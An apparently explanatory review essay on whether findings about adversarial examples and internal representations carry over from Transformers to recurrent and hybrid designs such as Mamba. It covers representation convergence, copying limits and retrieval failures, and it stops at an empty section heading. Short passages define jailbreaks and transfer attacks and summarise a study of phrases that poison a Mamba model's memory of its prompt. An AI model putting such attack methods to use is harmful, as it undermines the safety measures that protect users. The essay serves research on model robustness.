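# Do findings about adversarial examples and internal representations transfer across neural architectures?

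## Architectures, attacks, representations and three senses of transfer

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned by training on large amounts of data. Its architecture is the design that training does not change, especially how the network moves information between positions in a text or an image. Language models treat text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Most of them use the Transformer, in which each position can draw information directly from earlier positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the Transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and therefore as the main subject of that research.

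Most of what researchers know about attacks on large models and the models' inner workings thus comes from Transformers. Meanwhile, other designs that process text step by step with a fixed-size memory have come into use, and many recent models combine them with Transformer components. How much of the existing knowledge holds for these designs matters in practice, because a developer may test the safety of one design with a method that researchers developed on another. One view is that training data decides what networks learn, so capable networks end up with much the same statistical model of the world. The Platonic representation hypothesis is a well-known version of this view. The opposing view is that architecture decides what networks learn.

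### Attention and the recurrent state

Inside a Transformer every token has a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. An attention layer takes the vector $x_t$ of the token at position $t$ and multiplies it by three learned matrices. The results are a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. The layer then compares the query with the key of every position up to $t$ and outputs a weighted average of the values:

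$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query vector. The weights $a_{t,i}$ are positive and sum to one, so a key that matches the query well gets most of the weight, and the output is close to that key's value. The formula itself does not reduce the weight of distant keys. If a phone number appears on page one of a document and a question about it appears on page forty, the question's query can match the phone number's key directly.

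The price is storage. The model has to keep the key and value of every earlier token, in what engineers call the KV cache, and the cache grows with the text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, which introduced the best-known recurrent alternative, describe the trade-off as one of compression. Attention does not compress the context at all, which makes it both effective and expensive. A recurrent network squeezes everything so far into a state of fixed size. Each new token then costs the same as the last, but the output can only be as good as the compression. Mamba's update is

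$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at position $t$, $h_t$ the state after that input and $y_t$ the output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how the new input enters, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out.

Mamba belongs to the state-space models, recurrent networks whose update is linear in the memory, and the word "selective" in its description refers to the subscript $t$ on the three matrices. In earlier state-space models the matrices were the same for every token, so the state faded at the same pace whatever the text contained. Mamba computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token, and the step size in turn fixes $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, with $A$ a learned constant. In the simplest case that Gu and Dao derive, the update becomes

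$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

with a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A gate near 0 keeps the memory and skips the token, as one would want for filler. A gate near 1 wipes the memory and starts again from the token.

To test how much this matters, Gu and Dao had models copy certain tokens while ignoring filler placed at random between them. The same network reached 18.3% accuracy with constant matrices and 97.0% with selective ones.

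### The recurrent family, and hybrids

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has had gates of this kind since the 1990s, long before Mamba. Its gates also depend on the network's own previous output, so the update is not linear in the memory and training has to go through a text one step at a time. Mamba's linear update lets hardware process many positions in parallel during training. RWKV, a recurrent language model from an open-source project, grew out of an approximation to attention. Gu and Dao describe the core of its 2023 version as a ratio of two state-space models with constant coefficients. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented the seventh version.

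Several newer designs sit closer to attention. They compute queries, keys and values as attention does, but add each key-value pair into a matrix $S$ instead of keeping a list. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, write the update of Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, in this form:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, fades everything in the memory equally. Such a matrix can hold only as many fully separate pairs as its keys have dimensions, and past that point the pairs start to interfere. Gated DeltaNet, the design that Yang and colleagues propose, adds a targeted correction:

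$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

The term in brackets removes a share, set by $\beta_t$, of what the memory already holds under the new key before the new value goes in. The difference shows when a model has to retrieve a pass-key from a long text. At 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba-2 fell from 99.2% at about 1,000 tokens to 30.4% at 8,000, while Gated DeltaNet fell from 98.4% to 91.8%. The limit remains, though. On a harder version, where the model had to find a number in a mass of other text, Gated DeltaNet too was down to 29.6% at 8,000 tokens. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes how Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single $\alpha_t$ with a separate decay for each key dimension, so that one part of the memory can fade while another stays.

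A hybrid model mixes layers like these with attention layers. *Jamba* (2024), an early large hybrid, has about seven Mamba layers for each attention layer, and *Jamba-1.5* (2024) scaled the design to 398 billion parameters, 94 billion of them active. Kimi Linear combines Kimi Delta Attention with full attention. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) combines attention with Mamba-2, as do the larger Super and Ultra models in that family (NVIDIA, 2025). Developers use hybrids mostly to save memory. In *Hybrid thinking*, IBM's article on its Granite 4.0 models, a product manager puts the saving at up to 70%.

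By late 2026, hybrids are in wide use and purely recurrent language models are not. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It lists the designs of eleven models near the top of a September 2026 leaderboard for models with public weights. None is purely recurrent. Five mix recurrent layers with attention (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three Qwen3.8 models), and the other six use only attention, in most cases a restricted or compressed form of it. The paper also counts 17 hybrids among 27 releases of 2026, but that figure includes models that only mix different kinds of attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a hybrid from November, uses three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention.

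A leaderboard of open models does not measure how many people use each design. Still, a finding about pure Mamba is probably relevant to deployed systems mainly through hybrids, whose attention layers may make up for whatever the recurrent layers lose.

### Residual stream and recurrent state

Researchers use the name "hidden state" for two different things. One is the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Transformers have one and so does Mamba. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, write the update in the same form for both,

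$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$$

where $\ell$ counts layers. In a Transformer, $F_\ell$ consists of attention and a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately; in Mamba it is a Mamba block. The other "hidden state" is the recurrent state, the $h_t$ of Mamba's equation. It exists inside a single recurrent layer and passes from one token to the next. The residual stream therefore runs through the depth of the network at one position in the text, and the recurrent state runs along the text at one depth.

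The recurrent state is also much larger than the residual stream. In Nemotron 3 Nano, the residual stream has 2,688 numbers per token. NVIDIA reports that each Mamba-2 layer has 64 heads, each with a state of 64 by 128, which makes 524,288 numbers, or about 195 times as many. An attention layer in the same model stores two keys and two values of 128 numbers each, or 512 numbers per token, so the recurrent state is as large as the keys and values of 1,024 tokens. The recurrent state stays the same size as the context grows, while the attention layer would store about 512 million numbers at the model's maximum context of a million tokens.

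Most comparisons across architectures cover only the residual stream, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz explicitly exclude the recurrent state. This is reasonable because a Transformer has no recurrent state to compare. But even when two models' residual streams closely agree, one model may hold unexamined information in its recurrent state, which is much larger than the residual stream.

### Attacks, representations and what "transfer" means

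An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. A jailbreak is a related kind of input for language models, one that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the input on one model, the source, and uses it unchanged on another, the target. This doesn't require access to the target's weights.

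A representation is the vector of activations that a network produces for an input at a given layer. A feature is a structure in the space of those vectors, often a single direction, that tracks a concept and influences related behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but warn that the model may also encode refusal in other ways. A circuit is a subset of a network's components or features, and the connections between them, that jointly produces a particular behaviour.

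Saying that a finding "transfers" to another architecture can mean that the same phenomenon appears there, that the same method works there, or that the same object (an attack, a feature, an activation vector) works there unchanged. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that in the Transformers Pythia and Falcon, one direction accounts for an outsized share of the variation in the residual stream. In Mamba and FalconMamba, the variation spreads far more evenly, so the phenomenon itself does not transfer. Training data is an unlikely explanation for the difference between Pythia and Mamba, because both families learned from the same text collection with the same tokenizer.

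The linear probe is a method that transfers. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on representations to test whether they encode some property. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used probes to read off facts such as a person's occupation, and limited how many dimensions each probe could use. With the same limit, accuracy was closely matched in the two architectures. The weights of a probe trained on Pythia, however, are an object, and the matched accuracies give no reason to expect that those weights would work on Mamba.

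Text is the easiest object to test, since every language model accepts it. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) wrote short phrases that make a Mamba model lose information from earlier in its prompt. The same phrases left SmolLM3, a Transformer of similar size, almost unaffected, so the attacks did not transfer as objects. It is less certain how much of this difference is due to architecture, because SmolLM3 had also been trained to follow instructions and the Mamba model had not.

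Activation vectors are harder to classify. If two models have residual streams of different widths, a vector from one does not fit into the other. Even with equal widths, the coordinates may differ, because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the residual stream has no preferred axes and one could rotate the whole space without changing the computation. Two Transformers from separate training runs should therefore also use different coordinates, so a vector's failure to work unchanged in Mamba is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

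When a representation from one model does not work unchanged in another, the usual remedy is to fit a map between the two models' activations. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a small dictionary and a question about one of its entries. They then moved the activation vector that determines which entry the model looks up from one model to another. Between Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2, the transplant redirected the answer in 83% to 99% of cases on their main prompt format, but only after they had fitted a linear map between the two models' activations. Neither model's weights needed any adjustment. It seems fairest to call this transfer up to a linear map, and to compare it with what a fitted linear map achieves between two models of the same architecture.

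Evidence for one kind of transfer is weak evidence for another. Transformers and recurrent networks could both be vulnerable to jailbreaks even if no single jailbreak worked on both. A method can also work on a new architecture and show that the phenomenon is absent there, as when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured variation in Mamba. An attack that transfers unchanged might succeed on the two models for unrelated reasons. The transfer of objects is the most dangerous kind for someone defending a model, because it lets an attacker prepare on a different model. The dispute over data and architecture is mainly about whether phenomena recur.

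## The view that training data decides what networks learn

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the data. On this view, two networks that fit the same data well must have captured the same regularities, and their architectures only need to be flexible enough to express them. The representations of "Paris" and "France" would then be close together in every good language model because the two words occur together in the text. Some researchers similarly suggest that adversarial examples transfer because they exploit patterns in the data that many models have learned.

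### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave an influential early version of this view in *Zoom In*. After thousands of hours studying image classifiers neuron by neuron, they conjectured that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Their evidence was that two families of neurons appeared in four networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). Curve detectors respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Some low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. The high-low frequency detectors are perhaps the better evidence, because the researchers had not expected them.

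Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. A proper test would have to show that the same feature, and not just a correlated one, forms in many models. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs, so a high correlation between two neurons does not show that they detect the same thing. For circuits, the test would also have to show the same pattern of weights between the features. All four networks are also convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. That design favours small local detectors whatever the data, so finding such detectors in all four is weak evidence about architectures that work differently.

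### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extended the claim from single features to whole representations, and added that networks become more alike as they become more capable. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks increasingly capture the world that produced them. The hypothesis goes further than saying that the same data leads to the same representation, because it implies that two networks could learn from entirely different datasets and still converge, provided that both datasets reflect the same world.

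To compare networks whose vectors have different lengths and axes, Huh and colleagues use the kernel of a representation $f$, which is the inner product of the vectors for each pair of inputs:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

Rotating all the vectors together leaves the kernel unchanged, so the choice of coordinates doesn't matter. Two networks count as aligned if their kernels are similar. The main experiments measure this with mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), which is the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. A score of 1 means that every input has the same ten neighbours in both networks.

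Huh and colleagues compared how 78 vision models represented 1,000 photographs. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached 80% of the best model's performance. The models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while those that solved few differed more from one another.

This is decent evidence that training data matters, but a weak test of whether architecture does. Of the 78 models, 61 were ResNets, a convolutional design, and only 17 were vision Transformers. Forty-nine of the ResNets were copies of one small network, each trained with the same objective on a different image collection, some of them synthetic. Much of the variation in competence therefore probably comes from the images.

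In the other main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and compared the neighbours. For each pair of models, they used the pair of layers that matched best. The better a language model predicted text, the better it matched the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. Language models that matched a vision model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

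The highest scores were only about 0.16 on a scale that goes to 1. That is still well above chance, which Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, put at about 0.01 for this set-up. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. Researchers also disagree about how far such scores can be trusted. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement shrinks with larger collections of images, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that corrected scores support only local agreement. Still, any match between a model trained only on text and one trained only on pictures needs an explanation, and a shared architecture is not an obvious one.

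### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures. The first is multitask pressure. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer work for a thousand tasks than for ten, and predicting text from the whole internet amounts to a very large number of tasks. The second, capacity pressure, assumes that a best representation exists. Small networks may be unable to express it and learn different approximations, whereas large ones, "even of different architectures", can come close to it. The third is simplicity bias. Deep networks tend to find simple fits to the data, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

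The argument depends on the simplicity bias, because two networks can produce identical outputs from quite different internal representations. But what counts as simple may depend on the architecture. Attention can look up a name once a question about it arrives, whereas a recurrent layer must already have kept the name in its state. If the simplest solution for a Transformer is not the simplest for Mamba, a preference for simple solutions could lead the two to learn different representations.

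*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyses a case in which fitting the data is clearly not enough to make networks' representations match. The networks are deep but linear, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. If one layer stretches the hidden representation tenfold along one axis and the next layer shrinks it back, the output and the fit to the data stay the same, but the kernel of the hidden layer changes. Almost all perfect fits therefore have hidden representations that do not match from one network to another.

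Matching comes from a side effect of the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small random batches of data. To a first approximation, this method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell\|^2$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one example, $\nabla\ell$ its gradient with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The second term penalises large gradients. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the perfect fits with the smallest penalty all share one kernel, up to a scale factor. This holds for every pair of layers in two networks, even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs.

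The result supports convergence but attributes less of it to data. In this model, the data determines what the network computes, and the training method then selects the representation. The gradient penalty could be seen as related to the simplicity bias, though Ziyin and Chuang present it as a new mechanism for convergence. Their proof also requires the leftover error to be independent of the input, and they show that convergence fails otherwise. The proof does not cover Transformers or Mamba, because attention and input-dependent gates are not linear.

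### What an idealised network would converge to

Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation could be in a simplified world of discrete events that occur in sequence. Every event produces exactly one observation, such as a picture or a word, and no two events produce the same one. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that two observations drawn from nearby moments are $a$ and $b$, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their overall probabilities.

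The learner in the derivation is contrastive, which means that it learns to tell two kinds of pairs apart. With probability $p$ it receives a positive pair, two observations from nearby moments, in which case the pair $(a,b)$ has probability $P(a,b)$. Otherwise it receives a negative pair, two observations drawn independently, and the probability is $P(a)P(b)$. The inner product $\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle$ is the learner's estimate of the log-odds that the pair is positive.

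The expected error is smallest when the score equals the true log-odds, and Bayes' rule gives those directly:

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)\,P(b)} = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of $a$ and $b$, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The second term is the same for every pair, so the best possible kernel is the PMI plus a constant.

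Suppose that $a$ and $b$ each have probability 0.2 and their joint probability is 0.1. If they were independent, their joint probability would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The actual value is 2.5 times as large, and the natural logarithm of 2.5, the PMI, is about 0.92. If the learner receives equally many positive and negative pairs, the constant is zero and the score is 0.92, which corresponds to a 71% probability that the pair is positive. With four negative pairs for each positive one, the constant is log(1/4), or about −1.39, which lowers every score by 1.39 and brings this one to −0.47.

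Now suppose one learner sees pictures of the events and another reads words for them. Each event has exactly one picture and one word, so the probabilities are still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and the PMI is still 0.92. With the same mix of positive and negative pairs, both learners end up with the same kernel, and their representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The architecture only has to be able to produce the right inner products, whether it uses attention, convolution or recurrence.

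An exact solution may not exist, because some tables of numbers cannot be the inner products of any set of vectors. Huh and colleagues prove that one exists if different events occur together no more often than chance and at similar rates, and each event recurs near itself often enough. The pair in the example violates this condition, so the proof does not guarantee a solution. One may still exist, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

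The assumption that events and observations match one to one is a bigger problem. Suppose another event $c$ also has probability 0.2 but occurs with $a$ only 1% of the time, so that its PMI with $a$ is −1.39. If the language has a single word for $b$ and $c$, that word has probability 0.4 and occurs with $a$ 11% of the time, against 8% by chance, so its PMI with $a$ is 0.32. The picture learner can separate $b$ from $c$ (0.92 against −1.39), but the word learner cannot. Huh and colleagues concede that the derivation strictly holds only when no information is lost. They suggest that otherwise the information two sources share and each model's capacity limit alignment. Consistent with this, longer and more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

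The derivation's objective is also simpler than a language model's. A language model predicts the next token from everything before it, while the derivation considers pairs of single observations and ignores their order. Huh and colleagues cite related results for predictive models. But Transformers and recurrent networks differ mainly in how they carry information through a long context, which a table of pairwise co-occurrences doesn't capture.

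A small study of colour by Huh and colleagues is the most direct check on real data. They counted how often colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a set of photographs, then used the PMI computed from those counts to arrange the colours in space. The arrangement roughly matched both human colour perception and an arrangement derived from language models' representations of colour words. The image side involved no neural network, so the structure there must come from the data. This kind of evidence is strong, but the language side covered only 20 colour words, and colour may be unusually easy to recover.

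### Whether a co-occurrence statistic is a model of reality

Even if all the assumptions held, the networks would share a table of how often things occur together. *Reality and Practice*, a philosophical reply to the hypothesis, accepts the convergence and the mathematics but points out that the Platonic interpretation goes beyond both. Drawing on the later Wittgenstein, it argues that words and pictures fit together because people use them together in practice, and that the common geometry reflects one moment in a practice that keeps changing.

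Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that Huh and colleagues conflate. They accept that a shared structure exists, reject the claim that it represents the fundamental structure of reality, and take no position on whether it is growing, accurate, or becoming more accurate. Their best counterexample is the dragon. In both English and Portuguese text, the word for "dragon" lies close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. The representations align even though dragons do not exist. Ramidi and Scharp attribute this alignment to human experience, which leaves the same patterns in the texts and pictures that people make.

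Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a different problem, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs activate some internal state, and so does a horse in bad light. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs, and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog or badly lit horse", and is always right. Comparing kernels doesn't help, since two networks that make the same mistake would align perfectly.

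These objections seem right about the strong claim that networks recover the world as it really is. They are much less effective against the weaker claim that networks converge on the same statistics, which Landau and Keren themselves treat as a possible reading. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be only an index for observations, with no physical meaning. The weaker claim is enough for comparing Mamba with Transformers, because two networks can share a kernel whether or not it describes anything real.

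If human habits of speaking and drawing produce the shared structure, we can infer little from captions and photographs about networks that learn from other kinds of data. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose astronomy as a test, because astronomers can check the representations against physical measurements of galaxies. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that convergence between models does not imply that humans can interpret the shared representations.

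### More recent theories of the shared structure

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give data and architecture separate places in one formula. They write the representation of an object $X$ as

$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X) \odot M) + \eta$$

$Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the object has, and it depends only on the object. $M$ sets how strongly each attribute counts, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. $A$ assigns each attribute a direction, and $\eta$ is error. Architecture and training can affect all of these except $Z$. Two objects that share many attributes should therefore be close together in every good network, even if longer distances differ between networks.

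To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features usually aligned better across models than the original representations. Language models and text-embedding models also aligned better on common words than on rare ones, as expected if scarce data adds noise. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling also raised alignment, which the researchers interpret as the removal of bias from architecture and training. But this correction removes a difference in averages whatever its cause, so it doesn't show how much architecture contributes.

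Another line of theory concerns when two systems that make the same predictions must have similar internal states. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, models a network's picture of the world as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that turns a sequence of actions into probabilities for observations. In general, two transducers can behave identically and still have very different structures. If they are linear and minimal (as small as possible), however, small differences in behaviour imply only proportionally small differences in structure. This result would support the data view if trained networks contained minimal linear transducers. Cifuentes suspects that they might but knows of no experiment that has found one, and there is no obvious reason for a large network to be minimal.

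### What the view implies for Mamba and LSTMs

Huh and colleagues used only Transformers as language models and tested no recurrent or state-space models. They note that AI systems are becoming more uniform in architecture and concede that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may contribute to the convergence. If recent models resemble one another partly because almost all of them are Transformers, we cannot assume that the trend extends to Mamba.

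The capacity argument covers different architectures, so the hypothesis has a testable consequence. As a Mamba model and a Transformer trained on the same text both improve, their representations should become more alike, until they differ about as much as those of two separately trained Transformers. The hypothesis doesn't specify how fast this should happen or what level of similarity would count as success. Differences are also easy to explain away. If an LSTM predicts text poorly, one can say that weak models may differ, and if Mamba differs, one can blame the limited capacity of its fixed-size state. A fair test therefore has to compare models that perform equally well, and even then it may be hard to say what result would refute the hypothesis.

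Agreement between kernels would also not show that two networks compute their representations in the same way. Both might place the same sentences close together, one by using attention over earlier tokens and the other by using its recurrent state. The universality hypothesis covers circuits too, but it is hard even to state for such different architectures, because an attention layer and a Mamba layer have no corresponding weights to compare.

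Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, propose an explanation for the same similarities that doesn't require a common endpoint. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. In their account, systems share representations to the extent that they share constraints, which for a neural network include its data, objective and architecture. If all networks are approaching one optimum, their remaining differences should be idiosyncratic errors that fade as models improve. The constraint account predicts instead that networks with the same architecture should differ from others consistently.

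Bosch and colleagues draw most of their evidence from animals, people, and comparisons between people and networks. One result on language models fits their account. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a dominant direction in Transformers but not in Mamba-type models. This difference looks more like a systematic effect of architecture than random error, although they tested only two models of each kind.

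## The view that architecture decides what networks store and compute

On the opposing view, training can only select among the computations that an architecture makes possible, and it reaches some far more easily than others. Two networks could learn from the same text and still differ in what they keep from a long context and how they retrieve it. The view is strongest for memory, because a counting argument can prove that memory has a limit that no amount of training data can raise.

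### The copying bound

Suppose a recurrent network's state takes up $b$ bits, so it has at most $2^b$ possible values. If the network has to repeat a string after reading it, its answer depends only on its state when the string ends. If there are more than $2^b$ possible strings, at least two of them lead to the same state, so the network gives the same answer for both and gets at least one wrong.

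Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved this for every network with a fixed-size state, including LSTMs and Mamba. If a string consists of $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, then

$$P(\text{exact copy}) \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a larger network with the same state size has the same limit.

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.61$ bits, so the state has room for 2,050 tokens. A string one token longer needs about 32,015.4 bits, and the chance of copying it exactly is at most $2^{-15.4}$, or about 1 in 42,000.

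A Transformer avoids this limit because its KV cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a small two-layer Transformer can copy by lookup. It finds where the last $n$ tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that followed them. The lookup fails only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice. In a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from an alphabet of size $D$, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2/D^n$. For 300 letters from an alphabet of 26 and runs of five, that is less than 0.8%.

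The proofs concern what networks can represent, so Jelassi and colleagues also trained networks to copy random letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, and an LSTM did not learn the task. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba and the LSTM failed on strings only slightly longer than that. A Transformer with the position encoding from the proof copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly. It started to fail when a sequence of five or more letters appeared more than once in a string, which suggests that it copied by lookup.

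The comparison of language models is more relevant to the dispute. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, and Mamba predicted it slightly better than Pythia models of the same size. Jelassi and colleagues gave both a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. Once the list had 70 entries or more, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. The training data seems unlikely to explain this result.

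The counting bound doesn't explain it either, because the larger Mamba models failed to copy texts that their states had enough bits to hold. The trained networks did not store the information in a usable form.

### Which tasks favour which design

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, derive limits without counting bits. A model receives a stream of inputs $x$ and noisy responses $y = x^\top\theta + \epsilon$, where the vector $\theta$ is hidden and stays fixed throughout the stream. The model has to predict each response before it arrives. Its performance is measured by regret, the total extra squared error over $T$ steps compared with the best possible predictor. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average extra error shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average extra error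 stays above zero.

In the simplest version, the model only has to maintain an estimate of $\theta$. Arda and colleagues compare one layer of linear attention, which has no softmax (the exponential weighting in standard attention), to one state-space layer with constant coefficients. Both can weight past evidence only by its age. The state-space layer fades old evidence exponentially and achieves the lowest regret possible under that restriction. Linear attention weights a window of recent evidence equally, and its regret is at least $2/\sqrt{3}$ times as large (about 15% higher).

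State-space models also have an advantage when each response arrives a fixed number of steps after its input. A short convolution, which Mamba includes, can pair each input with its response, and the recurrent state can then maintain the estimate. Attention needs a second layer and a window that grows with $\sqrt{T}$. In a test with delayed rewards, the Transformer that reached a set score with the least memory used 5.2 times as much as the corresponding Mamba-2 model.

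The order reverses when a model has to find an item by its content. In this task, each input comes with one of $R$ keys, and the next response depends on the latest input that had a particular key. About $\log R$ dimensions are enough to give $R$ keys clearly different directions, and softmax can put nearly all the weight on a moderately better match. A state-space model must keep the $R$ candidates distinct in its state, so its width must grow almost in proportion to $R$. Going from a thousand keys to a million doubles $\log R$ but multiplies $R$ by a thousand, which is why Arda and colleagues call the advantage exponential.

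Their lower bound covers models whose gates depend on the input only in the first layer, whereas Mamba has such gates in every layer, so the evidence for Mamba itself is experimental. As $R$ rose from 8 to 128, the width a two-layer Transformer needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply. The advantage comes from softmax rather than from attention in general, because linear attention of any fixed depth fails this task at any width. Width is also only part of the resources required, since softmax attention still has to keep every token in its window.

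In experiments by Arda and colleagues, architecture strongly influenced which solution a model learned from the same data but did not prevent it from learning another. They trained single-layer Transformers and Mamba-2 models on two tasks. The best predictor weights all past evidence equally on the first task and fades old evidence exponentially on the second. On both tasks, the Transformer weighted past evidence more evenly, while Mamba-2 gave older evidence less weight. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the Transformer's regret on the first task, and the Transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the second. Both gaps largely closed when each model's initial weights favoured the other pattern.

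### Why retrieval breaks in Mamba

Limited storage does not seem to be Mamba's whole problem. When the question comes before the phone book, a model can ignore every entry except one. Small Mamba models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on such a task solved it, even on strings longer than those in training, but large Mamba language models do much worse. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) looked for the reason in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

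The larger model's accuracy fell as the phone book grew, but storage was clearly not the constraint. Each layer of the model has a state of 1,048,576 numbers, or about 16.8 million bits at 16 bits per number. The digits of 150 random ten-digit phone numbers take up about 5,000 bits, and the model needs only one of them.

Yarden and colleagues then put the word "target" in front of the right entry. On long phone books, this more than doubled the larger model's accuracy. Linear probes also recovered the target information from the recurrent state more accurately and in earlier layers. The problem therefore seems to arise when the model writes to its state, before it produces an answer.

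What a Mamba layer writes depends on its gate, the step size $\Delta_t$. Yarden and colleagues ran the prompt without the marker, but replaced the gate values at the ten digits of the target number with those from the marked prompt. Accuracy rose nearly to the level of the marked prompt, and the reverse replacement lowered it to the unmarked level. Multiplying the original gate values at those ten tokens by a large enough constant made retrieval almost perfect. This is good evidence that the gates cause the failure, because the rest of the network could do the task once the gates had suitable values.

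The gates have unsuitable values because the necessary information reaches them too late. With the marker, a probe on the residual stream could distinguish the target entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, the probe reached its full accuracy only after nearly ten layers, and the gates took several more layers to reflect the difference. By then, some of the layers that matter most for retrieval had already updated their states. A Mamba gate has no direct access to the question, so earlier layers must carry the question's content into the vector of each phone-book token.

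Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the design or ordinary language training causes the delay. The small models' success suggests that training contributes heavily, although matching a few letters is easier than matching names in a prompt. Even so, the delay is specific to this way of controlling memory, since attention keeps every entry available.

### Evidence from models of atoms

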